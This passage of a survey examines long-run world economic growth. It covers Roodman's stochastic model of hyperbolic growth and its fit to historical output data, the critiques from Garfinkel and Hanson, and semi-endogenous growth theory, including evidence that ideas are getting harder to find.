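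The economy cannot support its initial population, which falls, and after about 500 years almost nothing is changing. With Roodman's parameter values, investment just offsets losses when population is about a fiftieth of its starting level and technology is more than three times its initial level. The economy that started at 0.03117 passes just above this balance point, so its investment slightly exceeds its losses and growth builds up. The economy that started at 0.03107 passes just below it, so its investment falls slightly short of its losses, which lowers output and reduces investment further.

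The simulations do not reconstruct history, since there is no record of humanity losing 98% of its population before settling down, and ancient societies did not invest modern shares of their output. Kremer discusses a similar trap, which appears if his model allows people to lose technologies as well as invent them. He thinks it may explain the extinction of some small, isolated groups but matters little for the world as a whole.

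### How four inputs come to behave like one

Close to the singularity, depreciation stops mattering, and growth depends only on how the inputs affect one another. This effect is strongest for one particular mix of growth rates. The part of the economy's growth that follows this mix feeds back on itself more than any other part, so it comes to dominate, just as the fastest-growing of several investments eventually makes up nearly all of a portfolio. In matrix terms, this mix is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

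Roodman gives an exact solution of this kind for the case without depreciation. With the values in the table, each halving of the time left until the singularity multiplies technology by 2.3, population by 3.1, capital by 3.4, human capital by 3.7 and output by 6.8, and doubles all five growth rates. Because the inputs move in fixed relation to one another, the level of output determines the rest, and the growth rate of output depends on output alone. This is the one-variable law, with a B of about 0.36.

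When the effects of technology on the other inputs cancel, as they do in this example, B equals 1 − 1/S, where S is the left side of the instability condition. The small economy at the start of this account of the models, whose output went from 1 to 4 to 36, has no fixed factor and a φ of zero. Its S is 2, so its B is 0.5, close to the 0.55 that Roodman estimates from world output. But Kremer's model also gives a B of 0.5 if land's exponent is one third and φ is −0.5. An estimate of B therefore isn't enough to determine which inputs drove growth or how quickly ideas became harder to find.

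The mathematical argument for the one-variable law is strongest near the singularity, but nearly all of the historical record comes from long before any such date, when the inputs need not move together. For thousands of years, population growth absorbed most of the gains from better technology, and income per person barely changed. Later, both population and income per person rose. Roodman acknowledges that an equation for output alone may fail to reproduce both periods, because it doesn't track population and income per person separately. He adds random shocks to the equation partly to stand in for this missing detail.

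## Does the history of world output follow this law?

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were the first to fit the law to a long historical record. In 1960 they projected that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best curve had a scale effect of almost exactly 1, and the typical estimate lay within about 7% of the curve. The year of the singularity was uncertain by about five and a half years either way. Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, which explains the choice of day.

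The three researchers trusted their date for the singularity partly because earlier data gave similar dates. They calculated that population figures from Charlemagne's time would have given a date within 300 years of theirs, figures from Elizabeth I's time within 110 years, and figures from Napoleon's time within 30. The table compares their formula with actual population, using Roodman's series up to 2019 and the World Bank's figure for 2023.

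| Year | 1960 formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 24.8 | 7.6 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

For about thirty years the world had more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science*, listed in his *Papers on World Population*, was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The actual population fell below the prediction around 1993, and the gap then grew quickly. The United Nations now estimates the population at about 8.3 billion and expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. The US Census Bureau's figures, reported in Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026), are similar, with 8.2 billion people in July 2026 and a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092.

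The formula also fails for the distant past. It gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe. So its close fit over two thousand years did not guarantee that it would hold for earlier or later dates.

Yakovenko refitted the law to population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that no single version of it fits the whole period. Until about 3000 BCE, population grew at a nearly constant rate, roughly tripling every three thousand years. Growth then sped up gradually until about 1700, when the number of people added each year suddenly rose to about four times what the earlier pattern implied. Yakovenko attributes this change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Had the earlier pattern continued, the world would have about 0.8 billion people today. The simple law with B equal to 1 describes only the period from 1700 to 2000.

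This result is less secure for the early period than for the later one. Yakovenko's figures before 1800 come from HYDE, a database built for environmental modelling. Roodman avoids HYDE's population figures because its makers seem mainly to have filled gaps between older estimates, which can add false information. A stretch of steady growth in such a series may just come from filling the gap between two guesses. Yakovenko's forecast that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 also looks doubtful, since the UN's estimate of the current population is already slightly higher.

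### Kremer's estimates and Roodman's random shocks

Von Foerster's group fitted population to the calendar date. In 1993 Kremer instead tested whether the growth rate between one population estimate and the next depended on population at the start of the interval. This is closer to the theory, which does not involve dates. His series went back a million years. He estimated B at 1.03 in one specification and at 1.22 in another that used data only up to 1960, just before the worldwide fall in fertility. At 1.03 each doubling of population roughly doubles its growth rate, and at 1.22 it multiplies the rate by 2.3. The second estimate has a standard error of 0.11. (If a model is correct, the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.)

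Roodman objects that Kremer's method does not let bad luck accumulate. A plague in one decade leaves fewer people to have children and come up with ideas in the next, so its effects continue through the rest of the century. Kremer's method adds a single random error to the growth rate of each interval, whether the interval lasts ten years or a thousand. Its assumptions about decades therefore contradict its assumptions about centuries.

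At every moment in Roodman's model, output grows according to the law, loses a small fraction to depreciation and receives a random push up or down. The next moment starts from the resulting level. The mathematics comes from finance, where economists use it to price options on shares. For any starting level of output and any length of time, the model gives the probability of each possible outcome. Roodman calculates these probabilities for each GWP figure from the figure before it, then chooses the parameter values that make the actual sequence most probable.

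Small random shocks can add up to large differences. Roodman ran twenty simulated histories, all starting from the gross world product of 10,000 BCE. In one, output became infinite before 3000 BCE, while in others it was still finite in 5000 CE.

When Roodman tried both methods on simulated histories with a known B, the estimates from Kremer's method were nearly three times as scattered as those from his own. The comparison favours Roodman's method, because his model generated the simulated histories. To keep the model's mathematics solvable, he also had to tie the size of the random pushes to the B that governs growth, and he warns that this may misstate how much chance there has been in economic history.

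Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP record. They differ in when they start and in whether they include every year after 1950 or only every tenth year plus 2019.

| Start of data | Figures used after 1950 | B | Standard error | Median year of singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Every year | 0.52 | 0.03 | 2060 |
| 1 million BCE | Every tenth year | 0.63 | 0.04 | 2041 |
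| 10,000 BCE | Every year | 0.43 | 0.04 | 2073 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every tenth year | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2047 |

Roodman mildly prefers the last row. The paper is dated June 2020, but it appeared on the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026. Its data stop in 2019, so it doesn't cover the pandemic or the years since.

Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids the period before humans had language, when ideas may have spread no faster than genes. It also avoids the awkward result that the model, when fitted to the full million years and started from the tiny economy at the beginning of that period, gives a 98% chance that output never takes off. Either human history was a lucky accident or the model leaves out something substantial, and Roodman is certain that it does.

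Annual figures contain booms and recessions, which tend to reverse. The model has no business cycle, so in annual data the slowdown after a boom would count as evidence against acceleration. This is a fair statistical reason for using only every tenth year, but the choice also reduces the influence of recent decades, when growth did not accelerate. With annual data, 70 of the 98 GWP figures since 10,000 BCE date from 1950 or later, compared with 8 of 36 with every tenth year. Using every tenth year makes the median singularity date 26 years earlier.

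In all four versions, B is many standard errors above zero, which rejects the hypothesis that output has always grown at one constant average rate. Few economists would defend that hypothesis for the past twelve thousand years, however. The more serious alternative is that the growth rate rose in a small number of jumps, which this test does not cover.

### How closely does the law fit?

The fit looks excellent on a graph that gives each tenfold increase in output the same height. Most GWP figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. But GWP rose about 46,000-fold over the period, so a twofold error is hard to see on such a graph. The next table compares growth rates. The middle column gives the rate that Roodman's preferred estimates imply at the start of each period, leaving out random pushes. The last column gives the average rate over each period in the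 same data.

| Period | Growth implied by the law | Growth in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.08% | 0.13% |
| 1–1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.20% | 0.17% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.32% | 0.19% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.40% | 0.52% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.56% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1960–1990 | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| 1990–2019 | 4.1% | 3.4% |
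| 2018–2019 | 7.0% | 2.9% |

The law matches the broad rise in the annual growth rate of world output, from a few hundredths of a per cent to a few per cent, but it is often wrong by a factor of three or four for particular periods. The world economy grew at about a quarter of the rate the law implies in the first millennium CE, and at about three times the implied rate between 1870 and 1913.

The last row matters most for the date of the singularity. By 2019 the fitted law implied growth of 7% a year, more than twice the actual rate. The median date of 2047 assumes that the world economy starts from its actual size but grows at the rate the fitted law implies. Starting from 3% growth, as in the earlier worked example, would put the date near 2080.

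Roodman tests the errors more formally. If the model were right, the GWP figures would be spread evenly across its predicted percentiles, and one figure's percentile would not help predict the next one's. The preferred version passes the test for even spread, though Roodman suspects that this is only because 35 intervals are too few to reveal a problem. It fails the test for independence because errors in the same direction come in runs.

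A second version of the check predicts each figure using only earlier data. Fitted to data up to 1700, the model puts the actual GWP of 1820 at the 95th percentile of its predictions. The figures for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to predict them include the start of the Industrial Revolution. Roodman describes the figures since 1960 as low, and his plain-language account singles out the four from 1990 onwards. Growth was thus faster than expected for a century. Later it was slower than expected for decades, mainly because population stopped responding to output. Independent random pushes should rarely produce such long runs of errors in the same direction.

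Errors in the ancient data could also distort the estimates, so Roodman changed those data and refitted the model. Dividing the earliest GWP figures by 2.7, and later ones by progressively less, lowered B to 0.49 and moved the median singularity to 2050. Multiplying by the same factors raised B to 0.62 and moved it to 2043. The estimates changed reassuringly little, but each test shifted the whole ancient record smoothly in one direction, whereas the real figures may be too high for one century and too low for the next.

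As another check, Roodman replaced his GWP series with one by the economic historian Brad De Long, which ends in 2000. For a fair comparison, he also stopped his own series there. His series then gave a B of 0.60 and a median singularity in 2031, while De Long's gave 0.52 and 2022, a date that has already passed. With data to 2019, Roodman's series had put the singularity in 2047, so 19 more years of data moved the estimate 16 years later.

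The model fits income per person much less well. The estimate of B is 1.70 for world output per person and 0.95 for output per person in France, which stands in for the richest economies. Simulations that start from the incomes of 10,000 BCE typically reach infinity before 6600 BCE. A law with one variable does not easily reproduce the long period before incomes rose. Population alone gives a B of 0.56, about half of Kremer's 1.03, and a median singularity in 2175. The model fits GWP better, but partly because GWP combines population growth in the earlier period with rising incomes in the later one.

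### How do we know the output of ancient economies?

For most of the period, we have no evidence on output separate from population estimates. Roodman's series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, in 1990 prices. This is a guessed population of 4 million multiplied by an assumed income of $400 per person per year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for subsistence.

Maddison also estimated average incomes for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. For the dates in between, Roodman assumes that income rose and fell with population. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, GWP in the series rises 49-fold, with population growing 42-fold and average income rising less than 20%. Testing the law on ancient output therefore means testing it almost entirely on population.

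The assumption about income is wrong in at least one well-known case. Historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the same land, but in Roodman's series, world income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400 because population fell. De Long's estimates cannot be used to test whether income and population growth were related in the same way in the ancient world, because his method assumes they were. He measured how the two moved together between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, and used that relation to infer incomes as far back as a million years ago.

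The population figures are poorly supported too. For 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE, Roodman uses a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. They had some evidence, such as Roman and Chinese censuses, and wrote of their early estimates that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Different authors' estimates rarely disagree by more than 30%, but this is weak confirmation, because authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures. Population in the series roughly doubles every thousand years, from 7 million in 4000 BCE to 14, 27 and then 50 million, which looks more like a rule of thumb than the result of counting.

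Population estimates for earlier periods are less reliable. A widely used estimate that half a million humans were alive between 1 million and 500,000 BCE comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. But when Roodman multiplied the paper's figures for population density and inhabited area, he got 9.65 million. He wrote to Weiss, who readily assumed that the paper contained a mistake.

HYDE's stated uncertainty is about 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for 1 CE, 25% for 1700 and 5% for 1900. Roodman uses these ranges to give the oldest figures a third of the weight of modern ones. But even moderate errors can remove the acceleration within the ancient period. In the series, population grows by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, and by 0.064% a year from 1 CE to 1500. If the world had 252 million people in 1 CE instead of 168 million, which is well inside HYDE's range, growth would have slowed slightly,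 from 0.041% a year in the first period to 0.037% in the second.

Even much larger errors would not remove the difference between ancient and modern growth. If the population in 10,000 BCE was a third of the guess or three times it, average growth over the next ten thousand years was still between 0.03% and 0.05% a year, whereas world output now grows at about 3%. We can be confident that growth is far faster than it was in antiquity, but not that it was already speeding up before about 1500. The standard error of 0.05 on B does not include this doubt, because its calculation largely assumes that the pattern in the ancient figures is real.

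### Did growth rise in a few jumps?

If growth was roughly constant before the Industrial Revolution, one could describe history as a few long periods of steady growth, each faster than the last. Hanson (1998, revised 2000) develops this idea in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, using De Long's series with newer estimates of population before 10,000 BCE. He calls each period a growth mode.

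In the simplest version, world output is the sum of several sectors, each with its own constant growth rate. Suppose a farming economy doubles every 860 years, an industrial one doubles every 15 years, and industry starts at 1% of output. The whole economy then grows at 0.13% a year. A century later, industry makes up almost half of output and total growth is 2.3%. After another century, growth is about 4.6% and stays there. Growth has risen 36-fold, although neither sector sped up and the size of the economy had no effect on how fast either one grew.

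Hanson found that a sum of four such sectors fit two million years of output with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best curve of the kind von Foerster used. But one of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious historical meaning. The fit included it because the change from farming to industry was more gradual than a simple sum allows. Hanson therefore prefers a version with three growth modes and adjustable transitions between them.

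| Mode | Time for output to double | Date when the mode becomes dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE |

The smaller error is weaker evidence for these models than it seems, because each has eight adjustable numbers while von Foerster's curve has three, and a model with more adjustable numbers will usually fit better. The hunting mode also depends on very poor data, including the half-million estimate with the apparent arithmetical mistake.

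Hanson also fitted both versions to data up to 1900 and used them to predict the growth of world output in the twentieth century. The four-sector version predicted a 35-fold increase and the preferred version a 22-fold increase. The actual increase was 37-fold. Predictions of data left out of the fit are better evidence than the fit itself, although Hanson already knew what had happened in the twentieth century when he chose the form of the models.

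The preferred version of the sequence of modes, like Roodman's smooth law, predicted more acceleration than the world has had. If industry and the older mode had equal weight in 2020, world growth should have been about 5.5% a year, halfway between their two rates, and should now be rising towards 11%. The actual rate before the pandemic was about 3%.

Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, in *Malthus to Solow* (2002), explain a single jump with a more detailed economic model. Their economy can produce goods in an older way that needs land or a newer way that needs only labour and capital. Productivity improves at a constant rate in both. At first the newer way is too unproductive to be profitable, so everyone works on the land and population growth absorbs the gains. Once its productivity passes a threshold, workers and capital move into it, land stops limiting production, and income per person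 starts to rise. Growth eventually settles at a new steady rate.

This matches the steady growth of the richest economies over more than a century, which the smooth law gets wrong. But Hansen and Prescott choose how fast each technology improves. Their model explains why faster growth appeared suddenly after a long wait, but not why the newer technology was improving at all, or why at that speed.

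In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argues that the evidence supports a single transition around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as continuous acceleration. He tests the hypothesis that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the economy from the start of farming to the twentieth century. He says Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also examines archaeological datasets, some of which use radiocarbon dates to estimate population changes, and finds that the best-grounded ones are weakly in tension with the hypothesis. If a key parameter of Kremer's model were estimated from newer data, the model might no longer predict accelerating growth. Garfinkel adds that the model probably exaggerates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times.

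Roodman replies to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel mostly tests whether B is 1, although a singularity requires only that B be above zero. An estimate of 0.55 contradicts Kremer's value of 1 but not the idea of acceleration. Roodman also says that hardly anyone in this debate specifies how large or how persistent the random errors may be. Without that specification, any curve can be said to fit, because one can attribute every difference between the curve and the data to chance. Both points are sound, but a more careful statistical model does not improve the ancient population figures, and Roodman concedes that they may be too poor for the mathematics to add much.

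The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepts that the figures between 1 CE and 1500 may be worthless for measuring changes in growth. He argues that the case for continuous acceleration mostly holds without them, because the better data after 1500 show growth rising over several centuries. In Roodman's series, growth was 0.2% a year from 1500 to 1700, 0.5% from 1700 to 1820, 0.8% from 1820 to 1870 and 2.1% from 1870 to 1913. A sudden switch from one constant rate to another does not produce this pattern. Christiano also distrusts the radiocarbon estimates, because people who change how they live leave different kinds of remains, so the number of remains may change for reasons that have little to do with population.

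His point about the modern data counts against an abrupt jump, but less against a gradual one, since a growing industrial sector also raises total growth for a century or two, and raises it faster if several sectors expand in turn. The modern data cover only one acceleration, so they cannot show whether it was part of an older trend or the only event of its kind. The older data that might settle this are the least reliable. De Long's series can be read both ways. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes growth in the series as rising roughly in line with the size of the economy, while Hanson built his separate modes from much of the same series. *A note on historical economic growth*, a later blog post about this debate, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth, which seems about right.

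The two sides have moved closer together. Roodman now finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes and gives significant weight to the possibility that the episodes are over. Garfinkel concludes that there is less reason to expect another explosion in growth than the smooth law implies. But a history of jumps does not rule out another explosion. Hanson assumes that the next growth mode will resemble earlier ones and estimates that the economy would then double about every two weeks, though he bases this on only two or three previous transitions.

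### Five separated regions

Kremer had another test, which does not require knowing how fast ancient populations grew. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age divided the inhabited world into regions that had almost no contact until about 1500. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that could hold more people should have developed better technology. In a Malthusian world, better technology supports more people on the same land, so population density can serve as a measure of technology.

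| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa, Asia and Europe | 84 | 407 million | 4.8 |
| The Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.02–0.07 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

The order is broadly what Kremer's theory predicts. The largest region had ocean-going ships and printing, the Americas had cities and farming but few metal tools, and Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked several tools that Australians had, including the boomerang. The people of Flinders Island, a small island between Australia and Tasmania, died out a few thousand years after the sea isolated them.

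Five regions make a very small sample, and they differed in more than size. The biologist Jared Diamond has argued that Eurasia was fortunate to have many wild plants and animals that people could domesticate. Larger regions are more likely to contain useful species, so land area could help a region even if the number of inventors made no difference. Unlike an advantage from population, which increases as population grows, this advantage would be fixed and so would not lead to acceleration. Kremer also counts Eurasia and sub-Saharan Africa as one region, but Diamond argues, as Roodman notes, that ecological barriers slowed the spread of inventions between them.

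The numbers are also uncertain. Tasmania may have been more densely populated than Australia, which would reverse part of the order. Some scholars put the population of the Americas before Columbus at 50 million or more. Even then, the density of the Americas would be well below that of the largest region and far above Australia's, so the order of the three large regions is fairly certain.

The comparison also gives some evidence about the size of B. Suppose the 4 million people of 10,000 BCE had been spread evenly over the three large regions, and each region then followed the law separately with the same constants. If B is 1 and the constants are chosen so that Africa, Asia and Europe reach 407 million people by 1500, the Americas reach only about 2 million. With B at 0.55 they reach between 6 and 7 million, which is closer to Kremer's 14 million but still far below the higher estimates.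 The even starting point is unrealistic, because people had lived in the Americas for much less time than in Africa or Asia, but correcting it would lower both predictions and widen their gap from the estimates. If population size was the main difference between the regions, its effect on growth was probably weaker than Kremer's estimates from the world record suggest.

Roodman wanted to fit his model to separate regions before 1500, but found the data inadequate. Eurasia dominates the world total, so analysing it alone gives almost the same result, and the records for Africa and the Americas are too sparse. Kremer's comparison is therefore the closest thing to independent evidence for a scale effect in the distant past. However, it does not favour smooth acceleration over jumps. One explanation Hanson considers for his growth modes is that a larger economy has more chances to discover a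 faster way of growing. Under that explanation too, the largest region should have been the first to find one.

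## Why did growth stop accelerating in the twentieth century?

The leading explanation is that people stopped having more children as they got richer. Davidson describes how fertility fell from around 1880 in countries such as Britain, France and the United States, even though incomes were rising. This broke the ideas feedback loop, because extra output then mostly made people richer and better educated instead of increasing the population. Capital and technology still responded to output, but on this account that feedback was too weak to keep growth accelerating.

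The dates fit a demographic explanation reasonably well. Income growth in the leading economies looks steady from about 1900, roughly a generation after their fertility began to fall. Worldwide, population growth peaked in 1968, and growth in income per person peaked in the same decade. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, puts world growth in income per person at 3.1% a year in the 1960s, 2.1% in the 1970s and 1.3% in the 1980s.

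The gap between the two dates complicates the theory. If ideas cross borders, growth in the leading economies should depend on everyone who contributes ideas, and world population growth was still speeding up long after 1880. The theory therefore needs a further assumption, that most new technology came from the few countries where fertility had already fallen. This assumption is plausible for 1900.

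### Models that accelerate and then settle

Jones builds the change in family size into a model he circulated in 1999 and published in 2001. Parents divide their time between working and raising children. When wages are very low, a rise in wages leaves parents with more to spend beyond subsistence, and they have more children. When wages are high, parents give up a lot of income for each hour they spend on children, so they have fewer. Death rates fall as income rises.

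Together these effects make population growth rise and then fall with income. The population growth rate is about zero at an income of $250 per person a year (in 1990 dollars), a little under 2% at a few thousand dollars, and about zero again at $50,000. Jones based only the middle of this range on population data and had to guess the values at both ends.

In this model, inventions follow the semi-endogenous rule, with λ = 0.75 and φ = 0.5, and land has an exponent of one third. While people are poor, the model works much like Kremer's, whose formula gives a scale effect of about 0.58 for these values, close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55 from world output. The scale effect disappears once people are rich enough to want smaller families.

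A simulation that starts in 25,000 BCE produces thousands of years of near-stagnation and then an industrial revolution, but its population is consistently too high. To match the population record exactly, Jones adds temporary falls in productivity, for events such as the Black Death, and lets the share of output that goes to inventors, which he calls property rights, vary over time. The table gives the resulting average annual growth rates. The figures after 2000 are forecasts that assume the inventors' share stays at its twentieth-century level.

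| Period | Population growth | Growth in income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1900 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 1900–2000 | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 2000–2100 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 2100–2200 | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 2200–2300 | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Growth in the model accelerates and then settles, but too late. Income growth peaks around 2125, more than 150 years after the actual peak, and population passes 25 billion by 2100, about two and a half times the peak that the UN expects. The model shows that smaller families can end an acceleration, but it doesn't explain why growth stopped accelerating when it did.

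The simulation also suggests that population growth accounts for only part of the roughly 110,000-fold rise in new ideas per year between the earliest period and the twentieth century. Jones attributes a factor of 108 to the larger population, a factor of 4 to old ideas making new ones easier to find, and a factor of 245 to better rewards for inventors. In the simulation, the Industrial Revolution would have come more than 300 years later without the twentieth-century improvement in those rewards.

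Jones chose the inventors' share in each period to make the simulated population match the real one, so the factor of 245 combines the effect of patent law and similar institutions with everything else that made people more inventive. But if much of the acceleration came from a rising share of effort going into invention, part of the acceleration would have faded once that share stopped rising, whatever happened to the birth rate.

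In Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 model, faster technological change makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate them more. As Davidson explains, fertility in this model depends on how fast technology is improving rather than on how rich people are, as in Jones's model. Faster growth therefore lowers fertility, which slows growth, and slower growth raises fertility again.

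Davidson notes that growth has slowed over the past two decades or so, but families have not yet become larger. Births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to the UN figures that Roodman cites.

Galor and Weil's model and Jones's model explain the end of acceleration in similar ways but make different predictions about later growth. After the transition, Galor and Weil's economy behaves roughly like Romer's 1990 model, in which a constant population can sustain steady growth. Jones's economy behaves like a semi-endogenous model, in which steady growth requires a growing population.

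### Why a growing number of researchers gives steady growth

Under Jones's semi-endogenous rule from 1995, R researchers add δ × R^λ × A^φ to technology each year, where δ measures how productive research is. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = δ × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

More researchers raise the top of this fraction. Better technology raises the bottom, because φ is below 1 and ideas get harder to find. For growth to be steady, both must grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at a rate of n, the top grows at λ × n and the bottom at (1−φ) × g. Setting these equal gives

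g = λn / (1−φ)

which is the returns to research, r, multiplied by n. The economy also tends to return to this rate by itself. If technology grows faster, the bottom of the fraction outgrows the top and growth falls. If technology grows more slowly, growth rises. The constant δ has dropped out, so making all research twice as productive would not change long-run growth.

The formula explains why growth need not have become much faster when world population more than tripled between 1900 and 1990, even if more people produce more ideas. In this model, steady growth depends on how fast the number of researchers is growing, so a larger number growing at the same rate only keeps growth where it was. For technology to accelerate, that rate, n, must itself keep rising. It did so while higher output led to faster population growth, a relationship that ended with the demographic transition.

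The same formula implies that income growth should slow as population growth slows. The effect is gradual. If the number of researchers stopped growing, researchers would still find ideas, but each further 1% improvement in technology would take longer than the last. With λ at 1, the reciprocal of technology's growth rate would then rise by 1−φ every year, whereas it falls as an economy approaches a singularity.

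Suppose that 1−φ is 3.1, an estimate explained below, and that technology is improving by 1.3% a year, the rate Jones gives for total factor productivity in the US since the 1950s. With a constant number of researchers, its growth rate would halve in about 25 years and halve again in another 50. After a century technology would be 1.7 times as good as today, compared with 3.7 times at a steady 1.3%. Income per person would still rise without limit, even as its growth rate fell toward zero.

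Research effort would have to grow by 4% a year to keep technology improving at 1.3% a year. No large population has grown that fast for long, so most of the increase has to come from moving a larger share of people into research, and that share cannot exceed 100%. On this theory, the steady growth of the past century could not continue indefinitely.

### How much harder are ideas to find?

The figure of 3.1 comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the best-known attempt to measure returns to research. They treat growth as the number of effective researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth that each one produces. In all the industries, products and firms they examined, the number of effective researchers had risen substantially and research productivity had fallen sharply.

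The clearest example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means that research productivity fell by about 7% a year over roughly four decades.

The value of φ implied by such a fall depends on how much the technology improved over the same period. If chip density doubled every two years for about 43 years, it doubled about 21 times while research productivity halved about four times. Research productivity therefore fell by about 0.2% for each 1% improvement in density, and φ is about 0.8. Bloom and colleagues estimate that in the US economy as a whole, research productivity fell by 3.1% for each 1% improvement in total factor productivity between 1930 and 2015. If λ is 1, φ is −2.1 and r is about 0.32. Each doubling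 of technology then requires nearly nine times as much research to keep growth at the same rate.

Roodman recalculated the economy-wide figure to suit his own model, in which output itself is the research input. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers. Roodman divides the same spending by consumer prices. Research effort has grown faster by his measure because skilled wages have risen faster than prices. The 3.1 becomes 4.0, φ becomes −3.0, and each doubling of technology requires 16 times as much research. Both calculations use the same research record, so the lower φ isn't additional evidence of decline.

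Both estimates depend on official statistics for research and development. Jones points out that these define research much more narrowly than growth theory does, in which a new idea can come from anyone. If formal laboratories partly replaced inventors whose work the statistics missed, total research effort has grown more slowly than the statistics suggest, and the estimates overstate how quickly ideas are getting harder to find. The estimates could also err in the other direction, because some of the growth in total factor productivity came from a better match of people to jobs, and crediting it to research makes research look more productive than it was.

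### Why steady growth is hard to explain

Semi-endogenous models also appeal to economists because the alternatives tend to need a knife-edge condition. With a constant number of researchers, for example, technology grows at a constant rate only if φ is exactly 1. If growth starts at 2% a year, technology becomes infinite after 500 years when φ is 1.1, while the growth rate halves over the same period when φ is 0.9.

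The condition is less strict over shorter periods. Growth that starts at 2% stays between about 1.8% and 2.2% for a century as long as φ is between 0.95 and 1.05, which would be close enough to match the US record. But this range is still narrow, no obvious mechanism would keep φ inside it, and the economy-wide estimates of −2.1 and −3.0 are far outside it.

In 2007 Jakub Growiec proved that a wide class of growth models needs a condition of this kind to produce constant exponential growth. Roodman derives a special case that helps explain why. For an input to grow at a constant rate, everything that speeds up its growth must exactly offset whatever slows it down. Each input adds one such requirement. If every input responds to output, only a growth rate of zero satisfies all the requirements, unless the model's parameters happen to make one of them redundant. If one input grows at a fixed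 rate set outside the model, the others can settle at rates that depend on it.

As Davidson notes, something in the economy might enforce the condition, so the proof does not show that steady growth is impossible or a coincidence. It does mean that anyone who models steady growth has to explain what enforces the condition.

Semi-endogenous models rely on population growing at a constant rate. Jones has argued that population is the most natural place to assume constant growth, since people produce more people. That explains why births are roughly proportional to the number of potential parents, but not why births should exceed deaths by the same percentage forever. According to Roodman, US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Davidson still thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately explains the recent steady growth in income,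 so he expects income growth to slow this century unless AI prevents it.

Pietro Peretto tried to avoid the knife-edge condition in *Robust Endogenous Growth* (2020). Research in his model has increasing returns, which would normally make growth accelerate. But a growing economy attracts new firms, which spread research spending more thinly. Market incentives bring in these firms at the rate that keeps growth constant, so the model doesn't have to assume an exact value for a parameter.

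Davidson finds two of the model's implications implausible. The model requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, although a few large companies have come to dominate many markets. It also implies that if a government banned new firms, output would become infinite at a finite date, so the freedom to start a business would do society enormous harm. The second objection is more serious because it concerns the mechanism itself. Still, Davidson thinks the model makes it slightly more likely that growth will stay exponential, since some other market pressure might have a similar effect. The fall in fertility in Galor and Weil's model is another possible explanation for why growth stopped accelerating.

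### Did returns to research fall instead?

Acceleration might also have stopped because research became less rewarding in the twentieth century, regardless of any change in family size. This explanation has more support than the standard account suggests. Models that reproduce the earlier acceleration use much higher returns to research than the modern US estimates. The value of r is 1.5 in Jones's simulation and 2 in the combination of parameters that Kremer found to fit both past and modern growth, compared with 0.32 in Bloom and colleagues' work.

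The difference matters because r has to be larger than land's exponent, as in Kremer's model. If that exponent is one third, an r of 0.32 is slightly too small, and Jones shows that an industrial revolution would then never happen. So if land mattered that much in farming societies, either returns to research were higher at the time or the modern estimates are too low.

Nobody has measured whether returns fell around the time income growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating. The economy-wide estimates start about three decades later, in 1930. They show that returns were low from then on, but not whether they had recently fallen.

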